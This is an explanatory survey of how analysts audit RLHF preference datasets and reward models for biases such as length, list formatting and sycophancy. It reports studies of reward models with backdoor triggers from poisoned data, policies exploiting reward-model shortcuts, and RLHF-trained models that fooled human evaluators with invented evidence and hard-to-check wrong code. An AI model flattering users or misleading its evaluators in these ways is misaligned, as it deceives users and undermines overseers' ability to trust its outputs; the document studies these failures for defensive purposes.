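### Testing a feature by name

The simplest method is to choose a feature and count how often the answer with more of it wins. These counts can mislead when features occur together. In the invented dataset from the opening section, the longer answer won 600 of 1,000 comparisons. Suppose some of those answers contained bulleted lists.

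| Which answer has a list | Pairs | Wins for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the longer one | 600 | 420 (70%) |
| Both or neither | 300 | 150 (50%) |
| Only the shorter one | 100 | 30 (30%) |

These annotators prefer answers with lists, regardless of length. The longer answer wins 60% of the time only because it is usually the one with a list.

A regression can separate the two features. For each pair, the analyst records how much more of each feature answer A has than answer B, then finds the weights that best predict the choices:

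log(chance that A wins / chance that B wins) = β₁ × length difference + β₂ × list difference

If each difference is 1, 0 or −1, the table gives β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.85. A weight of 0.85 raises an even chance of winning to 70%.

### Length and lists

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues checked how often the longer answer had won in three preference datasets. It won 55.7% of comparisons in WebGPT, where people judged answers to questions, and 59.6% in a set of technical answers ranked by upvotes. It won 63.1% in RLCD, but that figure doesn't measure human preference, because a language model wrote both answers in each pair and the label depended on which prompt had asked for the better one.

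Lists seem to matter more than length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a collection that developers use to train reward models. When only one answer in a pair had list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon. These counts don't control for other differences between the answers, which may explain part of the effect.

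*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that longer answers also tend to win comparisons of medical advice. In its data, preferred answers tended to score lower on safety-critical criteria, so the extra length was not a sign of safer advice.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A word count cannot detect it, so *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which paid workers chose between two responses. For each of 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, GPT-4 recorded which answer had more of it. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

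With other features held fixed, answers that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred. This was consistently one of the strongest effects, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred. The labels therefore reward both agreement and truth, which conflict when the user is wrong.

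A feature such as "matches the user's beliefs" does not record whether those beliefs are correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) adds this information by using a language model to judge whether each user's claim is valid. The model also scores each answer from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it. Its judgements of inappropriate agreement matched those of human experts on about 92% of test items.

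They studied three datasets: HH-RLHF; LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers; and Community Alignment, in which annotators from five countries choose among four answers.

| Dataset | Chosen answer agrees more | Both agree equally | Chosen answer agrees less | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
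| LMArena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer wins about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and LMArena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

Much of this agreement was justified. For valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in LMArena. Invalid claims about morals or relationships are a better test of sycophancy. For those, the gap was 23.4 points in LMArena but only 3.4 in HH-RLHF, and annotators in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Even if annotators endorse only valid claims, a reward model may learn from their labels to reward agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore recommend checking the balance of valid and invalid claims before training.

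Sycophancy can also appear in tone. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language than the rejected ones, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

### Finding features without a list

Analysts test for length and flattery because they already suspect that the labels reward them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding features nobody has thought of. It starts with the answers and uses the labels only at the end.

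An embedding model first turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting B's numbers from A's captures how the two answers differ, but in a form people can't read. Analysts then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small neural network learns to rebuild each list of differences from a fixed set of features, using only a few at a time. Because of this limit, each feature tends to correspond to one recognisable kind of difference.

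Movva and colleagues used 32 features, of which about four were active for an average pair. A feature's value is positive if response A shows more of it and negative if response B does. Using 128 features produced more repetition and did not improve predictions of the labels.

To name each feature, a language model reads five pairs with high values on it and writes a short description of what separates the answers, such as "uses emojis". A second model reads 300 other pairs and, given only the description, picks the answer in each pair that fits it better. The analyst keeps the description if these choices correlate with the feature's values by more than chance would explain. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed this test. The average correlation was only 0.33, so many descriptions are rough, and the researchers advise reading some of the pairs before relying on a description.

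The last step is a logistic regression for each feature, with the difference in word count as a control:

log(chance that A wins / chance that B wins) = α + β × feature + γ × difference in word count

The researchers report each result as a change in win rate, which is answer A's chance of winning when A has the feature minus its chance when answer B has it, with length held constant. A change of −31 points means the answer with the feature wins roughly 34.5% of the time and the other wins 65.5%.

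### What seven datasets reward

Movva and colleagues applied the method to LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, a set of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, and two datasets called PKU-SafeRLHF and Tulu 3. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct. These are some of the effects they found:

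| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
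| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

LMArena voters vote against refusals, while HH-RLHF annotators prefer a refusal when the request is violent or illegal. Developers often combine preference datasets, and a reward model trained on both of these would get conflicting labels for similar answers.

To see how much of the annotators' behaviour the features explain, the researchers compared predictions based on the features with those of a trained reward model. They used AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random pair that response A won above a random pair that response B won. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Averaged over five of the datasets, the features scored 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, so the features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

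The gap between the features and the reward model was small on LMArena (0.700 against 0.716) but large on HH-RLHF (0.587 against 0.789), a difference hidden by the average. The list of features therefore misses most of what a reward model learns from HH-RLHF. The 23 features that Sharma and colleagues chose seem to have described that dataset better, since they predicted choices almost as well as a large reward model. This suggests that a well-chosen list is still useful when features can be discovered automatically, although the two studies used different samples and measures. One likely reason for the better result is that GPT-4 could judge qualities such as truthfulness, which embeddings of the answers mostly miss.

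### Relabelling and filtering

Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs with the strongest values on the refusal feature. In these pairs, one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other often produced unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. The researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs with the strongest values and trained a reward model on the result. Accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Random guessing would score 25%, so training on the original labels had made the reward model prefer unsafe answers. The swap did not noticeably change scores on other subjects.

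This worked because a small number of labels caused much of the harm. Sycophancy may be harder to remove. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models on random subsets of a large preference dataset. Small subsets did not make the models sycophantic, but about 75,000 pairs, less than 30% of the dataset, had as much effect as the full dataset. The paper concludes that the signal is spread thinly through the data, so simple filtering will not remove it. But random subsets are a weak test of filtering, because an analyst would try to remove the pairs that reward agreement most.

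### Compressing preferences into written principles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, describe a dataset with a short list of rules. The name comes from constitutional AI, in which developers write principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses them to judge answers. The inverse method starts with the judgements and looks for principles that would reproduce them:

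1. A language model reads each pair and its label, and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite answer.
2. A clustering program groups similar principles.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the analyst counts how often it picks the answer that the annotator chose.
5. The analyst drops principles that apply to few pairs or make predictions worse, and keeps those with the most correct picks after subtracting the wrong ones.

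Analysts test the resulting constitution by having a language model use it to judge pairs that were not used to write it. Findeis and colleagues did this with AlpacaEval, a set of 648 human comparisons. The constitution did not improve GPT-4o's agreement with the original labels, because GPT-4o's own judgments already tended to match the annotators'. When the researchers reversed every label, GPT-4o agreed with 34% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 61% with one. The principles therefore contain information about the labels. But if the language model and the annotators share a bias, the test cannot show whether a constitution has captured it.

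The method also estimates particular biases. A principle of choosing the overly long answer matched 57% of choices in LMArena and 58% in PRISM, close to the figure for WebGPT. One that favored numbered lists applied to fewer pairs but matched a higher percentage of the choices, with 62% in LMArena, 72% in PRISM and 73% in AlpacaEval.

Movva and colleagues compared the two methods, one of which they developed, by taking the top ten features or principles from each on five datasets. With length held constant, 43 of their 50 features were statistically significant predictors of the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles also did not capture LMArena voters' preference for unsafe answers, but they did better than the features on PKU-SafeRLHF when both sets were in the same regression. The principles tended to be broader, such as answering directly and with specifics, so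 an analyst could reasonably use both methods.

Other researchers have adapted these ideas. *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses language models to condense reasons for preferences into named scales, and *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) looks for the features that LLM judges reward.

### Preferences that a dataset cannot measure

The principles in a constitution describe expressed preferences, the features that predict which answer annotators chose. Movva and colleagues distinguish these from measurable preferences, the features that differ between the answers in a pair. Analysts can learn from a dataset what annotators think of a feature only if the feature is measurable.

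Suppose both answers in every pair are equally honest. The honesty difference is then zero throughout, and the regression contains the term

β × 0 = 0

Any value of β fits the labels equally well, because the labels would be the same whether annotators cared about honesty more than anything else or not at all. Finding no effect of honesty in such a dataset therefore doesn't show whether annotators value it.

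What a dataset can measure depends on how its answers were generated. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers were sampled independently from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. For Community Alignment, a single model was instructed to write four answers at once that represent diverse values. Those answers differ more in content, such as whether they discuss social justice or give practical suggestions.

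In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper that introduced Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured how much ordinary sampling leaves out. They give the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some users would want an answer that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but annotators can't show a preference for the religious answer if every option is secular. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide differences in the values people preferred in answers. The 21 models they tested mostly gave answers that favoured secular reasoning and personal autonomy.

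The researchers then checked how often a set of four answers included at least one that expressed a given value.

| Value | Answers sampled independently | Answers written together to be diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional or religious belief | 15% | 60% |
| Economic and physical security | 30% | 53% |

Asking for diverse answers helped a lot, but each value was still missing from many sets of answers. A developer can run this check before paying for any labels because it needs only the answers.

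### Associations that may not be causes

A feature can predict annotators' choices without influencing them. In Community Alignment, annotators tend to reject answers that emphasise sustainability, even though 75% of them describe their politics as centrist or left-leaning. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the user's question. Annotators were probably marking down answers for going off topic. A reward model could still learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even when the user asks about it.

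The people who write the prompts can also distort the results. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon and like the jargon. Suppose experts supply 80 of the 100 pairs in which one answer has more jargon, and choose that answer 70% of the time. Other users supply the other 20 and choose it 30% of the time. The jargon-heavy answer wins 62 of the 100 comparisons. But if only a tenth of the chatbot's users are experts, the average user would choose it 34% of the time. To correct the estimate, the analyst needs to know who wrote each prompt, or to assign prompts to annotators at random.

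Some features occur together so consistently that no regression can separate them. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how experts compare written work, the longer answer was also the better one in 99.3% of the original human comparisons. The researchers generated new versions in which the weaker answer was longer and asked the same annotators to judge again. They still could not isolate the effect of length, because a longer version may contain more useful analysis and rewriting may change its quality in other ways. Counterfactual pairs, covered in the next section, are meant to change one feature at a time.

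Some evidence suggests that the discovered features reflect annotators' reasons. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and Movva and colleagues did not use these explanations to find the features. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the four most active features for the pair of answers, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. But people's explanations of their own choices are often unreliable.

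A reward model can learn any feature that predicts the labels, so analysts may not need to know why a feature predicts them to anticipate what the model will learn. But developers need to know why if they want to correct the data. For example, if annotators dislike irrelevant answers, teaching the reward model to favour sustainability would not solve the problem.

### When a preference counts as an error

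Proving that a feature such as style caused annotators' choices would not show that those choices were wrong. *compar:IA* (2026), an account of a French government website that collects votes on chatbot answers, notes that the influence of style is hard to separate from genuine preference. It describes many such effects as tendencies in human judgement rather than annotation errors.

Votes against refusals are correct labels if LMArena's organisers want to know which models their visitors like, but many of them are errors if a developer wants a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests. When Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature, the LMArena ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Which ranking is correct depends on what it is meant to measure.

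Community Alignment annotators strongly prefer lists to paragraphs on average, but the researchers estimate that 18% of them prefer paragraphs. If the target is an answer that suits each reader, the average preference is wrong for those annotators. If the target is factual accuracy, either preference is an error whenever it leads annotators to choose the less accurate answer.

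## Probing a trained reward model

Analysts can learn from a preference dataset only about features that differ within its pairs. With a trained reward model, they can score any answer as often as they like, including one they have edited to change a single feature. The reward model can also have biases that were never in the labels, and these can reach the policy.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist despite earlier work on all three. They also found biases linked to the style of particular language models and to the order of answers.

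Some probes need only the reward model's scores. Others need access to the calculations that produce them.

### Counterfactual pairs

The simplest test compares the average score of answers that have a feature with that of answers that don't. Like simple counts of preference labels, it can mislead when features occur together. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of negative film reviews that also contain more typos. A reward model that penalises only typos would then seem to penalise negativity.

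A counterfactual pair avoids this by changing one feature of an answer and keeping everything else the same. The effect of the feature is the average difference in score:

effect = average of [R(answer with the feature) − R(same answer without it)]

where R is the reward model's score. Writing thousands of pairs by hand would be slow, so analysts give the job to a language model, with an instruction such as to make a review negative and change nothing else. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice each cost Reber and colleagues about $60.

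But language models change other things too. GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever the instruction. To see how much this matters, the researchers picked a feature that should have no effect on the score: whether a review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. GPT-4o then rewrote each review to start with the other kind of letter, and rewrote the result to switch it back. These are the scores for two of the reviews:

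| Original review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, many typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

Comparing each original with its first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the first review's score by 2.0 points and does not change the second's, for an average effect of −1.0. The 2.0-point difference is actually the penalty for typos, which GPT-4o had removed in the rewrite.

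RATE corrects for this by comparing the two rewrites with each other and leaving out the original. Both have passed through GPT-4o, so neither has typos. The formula depends on whether the original had the feature:

- With the feature: effect = R(second rewrite) − R(first rewrite)
- Without the feature: effect = R(first rewrite) − R(second rewrite)

For the two reviews, this gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 and −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1, which average −0.05. In the full experiment, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the researchers added typos, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

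The correction assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of the feature. The first assumption can easily fail for length. If a rewriter adds facts when it lengthens an answer and drops facts when it shortens one, the longer version always contains more facts, and a second rewrite won't cancel the difference. Reber and colleagues concede that judging the quality of a rewrite is subjective, though they found it fairly easy by reading examples.

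On several leading reward models, RATE estimated much smaller effects of length than the simple comparison of averages. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of how researchers measured it. Developers designed one of these models to correct several biases of another, including length bias. By RATE's estimate, the improvement was smaller than it first appeared, and the newer model may have started to penalise complex answers.

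### Putting the same pairs to people

A counterfactual pair can show that a feature raises the score, but not whether the answer deserves the higher score. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore collected human judgments as well. They used the double-rewrite method to make 100 pairs for each of five features: length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, and the majority view counted. The questions for sycophancy all expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The questions for vagueness were about language-processing research, where vagueness is clearly a flaw.

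The study tested four reward models trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was above 50%, worse than chance, for jargon and vagueness, but only 12.6% for lists. The models favoured the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose lists about as often, so the high rate alone does not show that the models overvalue lists.

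For sycophancy, reward models and people favoured the flattering version at similar rates, but they disagreed on 40.6% of the individual pairs. Three LLM judges were more clearly biased, choosing the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

These disagreement rates may be somewhat too high. People could call a pair a tie, and the researchers' formula counts a tie as not preferring the edited version. A reward model almost never gives two answers the same score, so it was counted as wrong whenever it scored the edited version of a tied pair even slightly higher.

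### Searching for extreme scores

Counterfactual pairs test only the features an analyst has thought of. To find others, an analyst can search for the answers a reward model scores highest and lowest. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this exhaustively for one-token answers. A token is a word or part of a word that a language model handles as a unit. Their main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and ten reward models scored every token in their vocabularies as an answer. The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

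Two models from the same developer gave very different results. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first, and most of its lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, including "blacks" and "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that the models learn to penalise such words themselves because they appear disproportionately in the rejected answers of the training data.

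They also asked for the worst thing ever. A good answer to one question should be a bad answer to the other, but a few tokens, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. These are a warning sign because a policy could use them to score highly without addressing the question.

The researchers compared the reward models' rankings with human rankings from EloEverything, a website where people have made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.29 between a reward model and people, and 0.55 between two reward models. People ranked "Universe" first among more than 7,000 items, but its average rank across the models was 320th. "Black people" came about 203rd in the human ranking but averaged 6,591st across the models.

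The gap for "Universe" may mean little, because the website asks which item users "rank higher" and some may be voting for importance. Its users also probably don't represent the public. But neither problem obviously explains the much larger gap for "Black people".

One-word answers are an odd test for models that normally score paragraphs. Christian and colleagues also searched for longer sequences with extreme scores and found similar patterns. Even so, an analyst should follow up a suspicious word with counterfactual pairs, such as ordinary answers that mention one group or another. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, then filters them with counterfactual tests. In one reward model, this left six candidate biases.

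### Looking inside the model

Analysts who have access to a reward model's weights can examine its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce a score. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies cases in which a model reverses its ranking of two answers after an edit that doesn't change their meaning. Some edits were paraphrases, and others added a phrase calling an answer safe or harmful. The study also included a reward model that had been trained on poisoned data and reversed its preferences when a trigger word appeared in the prompt.

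The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, described in the previous section, on the activations. They trained classifiers on either the autoencoders' features or the raw activations to distinguish the reversed pairs from ordinary ones. The table shows the percentage of HH-RLHF pairs that the classifiers sorted correctly. The first two rows are for a leading reward model and the last is for the poisoned one.

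| Edit | Raw activations | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 50.9% | 94.6% |
| Added phrase | 68.9% | 93.9% |
| Trigger word | 54.3% | 92.7% |

Repairing the scores was harder than detecting the problem. In the leading reward model, a correction based on the autoencoder's features restored the right order for 81.3% of the pairs that an added phrase had reversed, but only 20.5% of those that a paraphrase had reversed. Some paraphrases may have deserved a different score. One turned a gentle remark about drinking into a breezy one beginning with "Wow", which a person might also like less.

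An analyst who already suspects a particular bias can look for the part of the model that produces it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) identifies neurons linked to five features, including length, bold text and exclamation marks. The paper leaves open how well the method would work for biases nobody has named. Fein and colleagues look for a simple direction in the activations that they can subtract to remove the bias, which works for some biases but not others.

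Similar probes can work on the policy itself. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* uses a fine-tuned model's activations to estimate the feedback the model learnt from, then compares the estimates with the true feedback.

### Whether the bias comes from the labels

If a reward model favours padded answers, the annotators may have favoured them too, or the model may have learnt a shortcut that the labels don't support. To find out which, an analyst can compare three sets of judgements on the same counterfactual pairs. In this invented example, one version of each answer contains padding but no extra information.

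| Judge | Preference for the padded version |
|---|---|
| Experts who check how useful each answer is | 50% |
| The original annotators, with their original instructions | 60% |
| The reward model's average predicted probability | 75% |

The ten-point gap between the experts and the annotators is a bias in the labels. Correcting the labels might not remove the 15-point gap between the annotators and the reward model, because the model added that bias.

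The last row uses the probability that the model predicts from the difference in scores, because counting how often the padded version scores higher would be misleading. A reward model that had learnt the annotators' 60% preference perfectly would score every padded version 0.41 higher, so the count would give 100% rather than 60%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues came close to making this comparison. They had the training labels and fresh human judgements of the edited pairs, though not from the original annotators. They also counted how often each version scored higher, a method that can exaggerate a weak preference but is less likely to reverse one. Averaged over the five features, people were slightly less likely to prefer answers with more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12), but a strong reward model tended to score those answers higher (+0.36).

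The reward models favoured vague answers much more than people did, even though vagueness correlated with preference about as strongly in the training labels as in the fresh judgements. This suggests that the models had learnt a shortcut. Jargon is a less clear case because the training labels slightly favoured it, which may partly explain the models' preference for it.

Such a shortcut may come from the base model, the language model that developers adapt to produce scores. The study of single tokens had already found a hint of this, because common words tended to score higher than rare ones. In some models, this held even after the researchers allowed for how positive the words were.

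A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), investigated why some models preferred "love" and others "freedom". Across ten reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma models favoured words about relationships. The Llama and Gemma language models showed the same difference before any preference training.

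The researchers then trained their own reward models from one Llama and one Gemma model, using the same labels and settings. With about 77,000 labels, the gap narrowed during the first third of training but never closed. With another dataset, they needed around 100,000 labels or more to reduce it substantially. Models built on Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models after training on 100,000 labels.

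The labels were identical, so the lasting difference must come from the base models. Each reward model could still agree with its labels. Preference data may contain few comparisons that bear on love and freedom, and a base model's tendency can survive where the labels don't settle a question. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models also inherit a preference for answers written by their own base model, even after researchers account for the training data.

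The opposite experiment keeps the base model and changes the labels. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) started with preferences between job recommendations and flipped a growing share of those that went against gender stereotypes. They then used reward models trained on these labels to choose training examples for a policy. The share of stereotyped recommendations rose with the share of flipped labels, so in this case the bias came from the labels. The share also rose for film recommendations, which the policy's training had not included.

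### Correcting the reward model

The source of a bias affects which remedy will work. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct shortcuts by training on extra pairs with an unwanted feature added to the rejected answer. This reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original models had not favoured either feature more often than people did, so there was no excess to remove.

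For seven named features, *BiasReducer* (2026) compares this kind of retraining with edits to the reward head, the final part of the model that turns activations into a score. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid naming the bias in advance. Their reward model divides its internal representation into a part that predicts people's choices and a part that should not, and calculates the score from the first part alone. They report that this makes scores less sensitive to length and sycophancy. However, the method learns this division from the preference labels, so if annotators consistently reward length, the labels provide no basis for excluding it.

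### When removing one bias strengthens another

Most reward models have several biases. If a developer removes one, training may push the policy towards another that still raises the score. *Reward Bias Substitution* names this problem and demonstrates it by training a small Llama model against a leading reward model, with a length penalty subtracted from the score for each token in an answer.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
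|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Correct answers on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge | 56% | 41% |

Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the change. The paper's explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models tend to reward answers that sound confident. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test and answer length would have thought the penalty had worked.

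The paper also proves that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule out this kind of failure. A standard correction estimates how much length contributes to the score across the test answers and subtracts that amount. This makes the measured length bias on those answers zero by construction and leaves the measured reward for confidence unchanged. But the policy writes different answers, in which length and confidence may be related differently.

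The proof constructs four cases that differ only in the starting policy and have identical test results, even when the test includes the true quality of every answer. In the first case, the correction works. In the second, the answers improve overall, but another bias changes too. In the third, the bias moves to another feature and quality doesn't improve. In the fourth, the correction goes too far and makes the answers worse.

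The researchers also retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all prompts in one test set, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But a developer needs to know how a reward model compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four strongest models now favoured shorter answers. In three of the four, length and score were more strongly correlated than before the correction.

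To check a correction properly, a developer must examine the resulting answers, either by training a policy or by generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. The paper recommends doing this with at least two starting models and tracking confidence and sycophancy as well as length and correctness, though even this check covers only the features on the developer's list. None of the 30 published works the paper surveyed had enough evidence to show that a correction had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

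### Rewards built from named criteria

Gaebler and colleagues designed a reward model whose biases are easier to see. With the help of a language model, they turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty. Their experiments used 89 of these, mostly criteria on which the answers varied. A language model scores each answer on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum:

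reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₈₉ × score₈₉

The researchers choose the weights that best predict a set of rankings. This resembles the regressions that analysts use to study preference data, but here the regression is the reward model. If an undesirable behaviour gets a positive weight, a developer can see and change that weight before training the policy.

Sycophancy is hard to recognise from a single answer because agreement may be sincere. The grader therefore compares the answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. This is another counterfactual comparison, one that changes the prompt.

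Three language models supplied the rankings, following a constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy. When the researchers fitted the reward to Gemma's rankings, sycophancy still got a positive weight. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers then added a penalty for sycophancy and used the new reward to choose training examples. After training, all three models' ratings of poems and mathematical solutions depended much less on whether the user claimed to like them. The improvement extended to written arguments, which the researchers had left out of training.

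The named criteria also blocked most of the gender bias the researchers had added to the labels. One criterion measures whether an answer treats comparable people differently because of characteristics such as gender, but it doesn't record which group benefits. The reward model therefore had no direct way to favour stereotypes, and the share of stereotyped recommendations barely changed as the researchers flipped more labels. Leaving neighbourhood out of a model trained on arrests can help for the same reason.

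A positive weight on sycophancy may partly reflect a preference for warmth if sycophantic answers also tend to be warm and no criterion measures warmth. A policy could also learn to score highly through a new behaviour that the criteria don't measure. Gaebler and colleagues selected the best answers from fixed sets and trained on those, so their results don't show whether a policy trained directly against the reward would do this.

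## Comparing preference labels with correct answers and later outcomes

A user who gives a chatbot's advice a thumbs-up is in effect predicting that the advice is right or will help. For some requests, analysts can check that prediction against a known correct answer, such as the output a program should produce. For others, they have to wait for the outcome, such as whether a buyer finds that the recommended television has the right features.

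### Approval and correctness

Suppose evaluators judge 100 answers from a model before training and 100 after it, and that 50 are correct each time.

| Model | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Total approved | Evaluators' mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 60 | 30 |
| After training | 40 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 75 | 45 |

Approval rises by 15 points, but all the extra approvals go to wrong answers, so the evaluators also make 15 more mistakes. A developer who sees only the approvals cannot tell this apart from a real improvement.

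Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models with RLHF on two tasks and had the evaluators judge answers from before and after training, without saying which were which. In the first task, the model answered a question about a long passage by picking one of two options and arguing for it. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes. In the second, the model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. The students could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

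The reference measures were more careful versions of the same checks. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answer to each question, and each programming problem had about 34 tests.

The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once against a reward model fitted to LMArena votes and once against one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments. For programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because the students judging the programs mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for correctness.

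| Task and reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LMArena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only the questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. In all three cases, correctness barely changed. On programming, as in the invented example, approval and the error rate rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs.

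The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness does not explain the result. But those programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the students wrote. On the reading task, the trained model gave more convincing invented evidence for wrong answers.

### Doubts about the training

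Wen and colleagues presented these results as a side effect of ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found two serious problems with the question-answering experiment. The program cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model did not receive the passage. A model trained under those conditions can still learn to sound correct, but has little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model chose the same option about 98% of the time.

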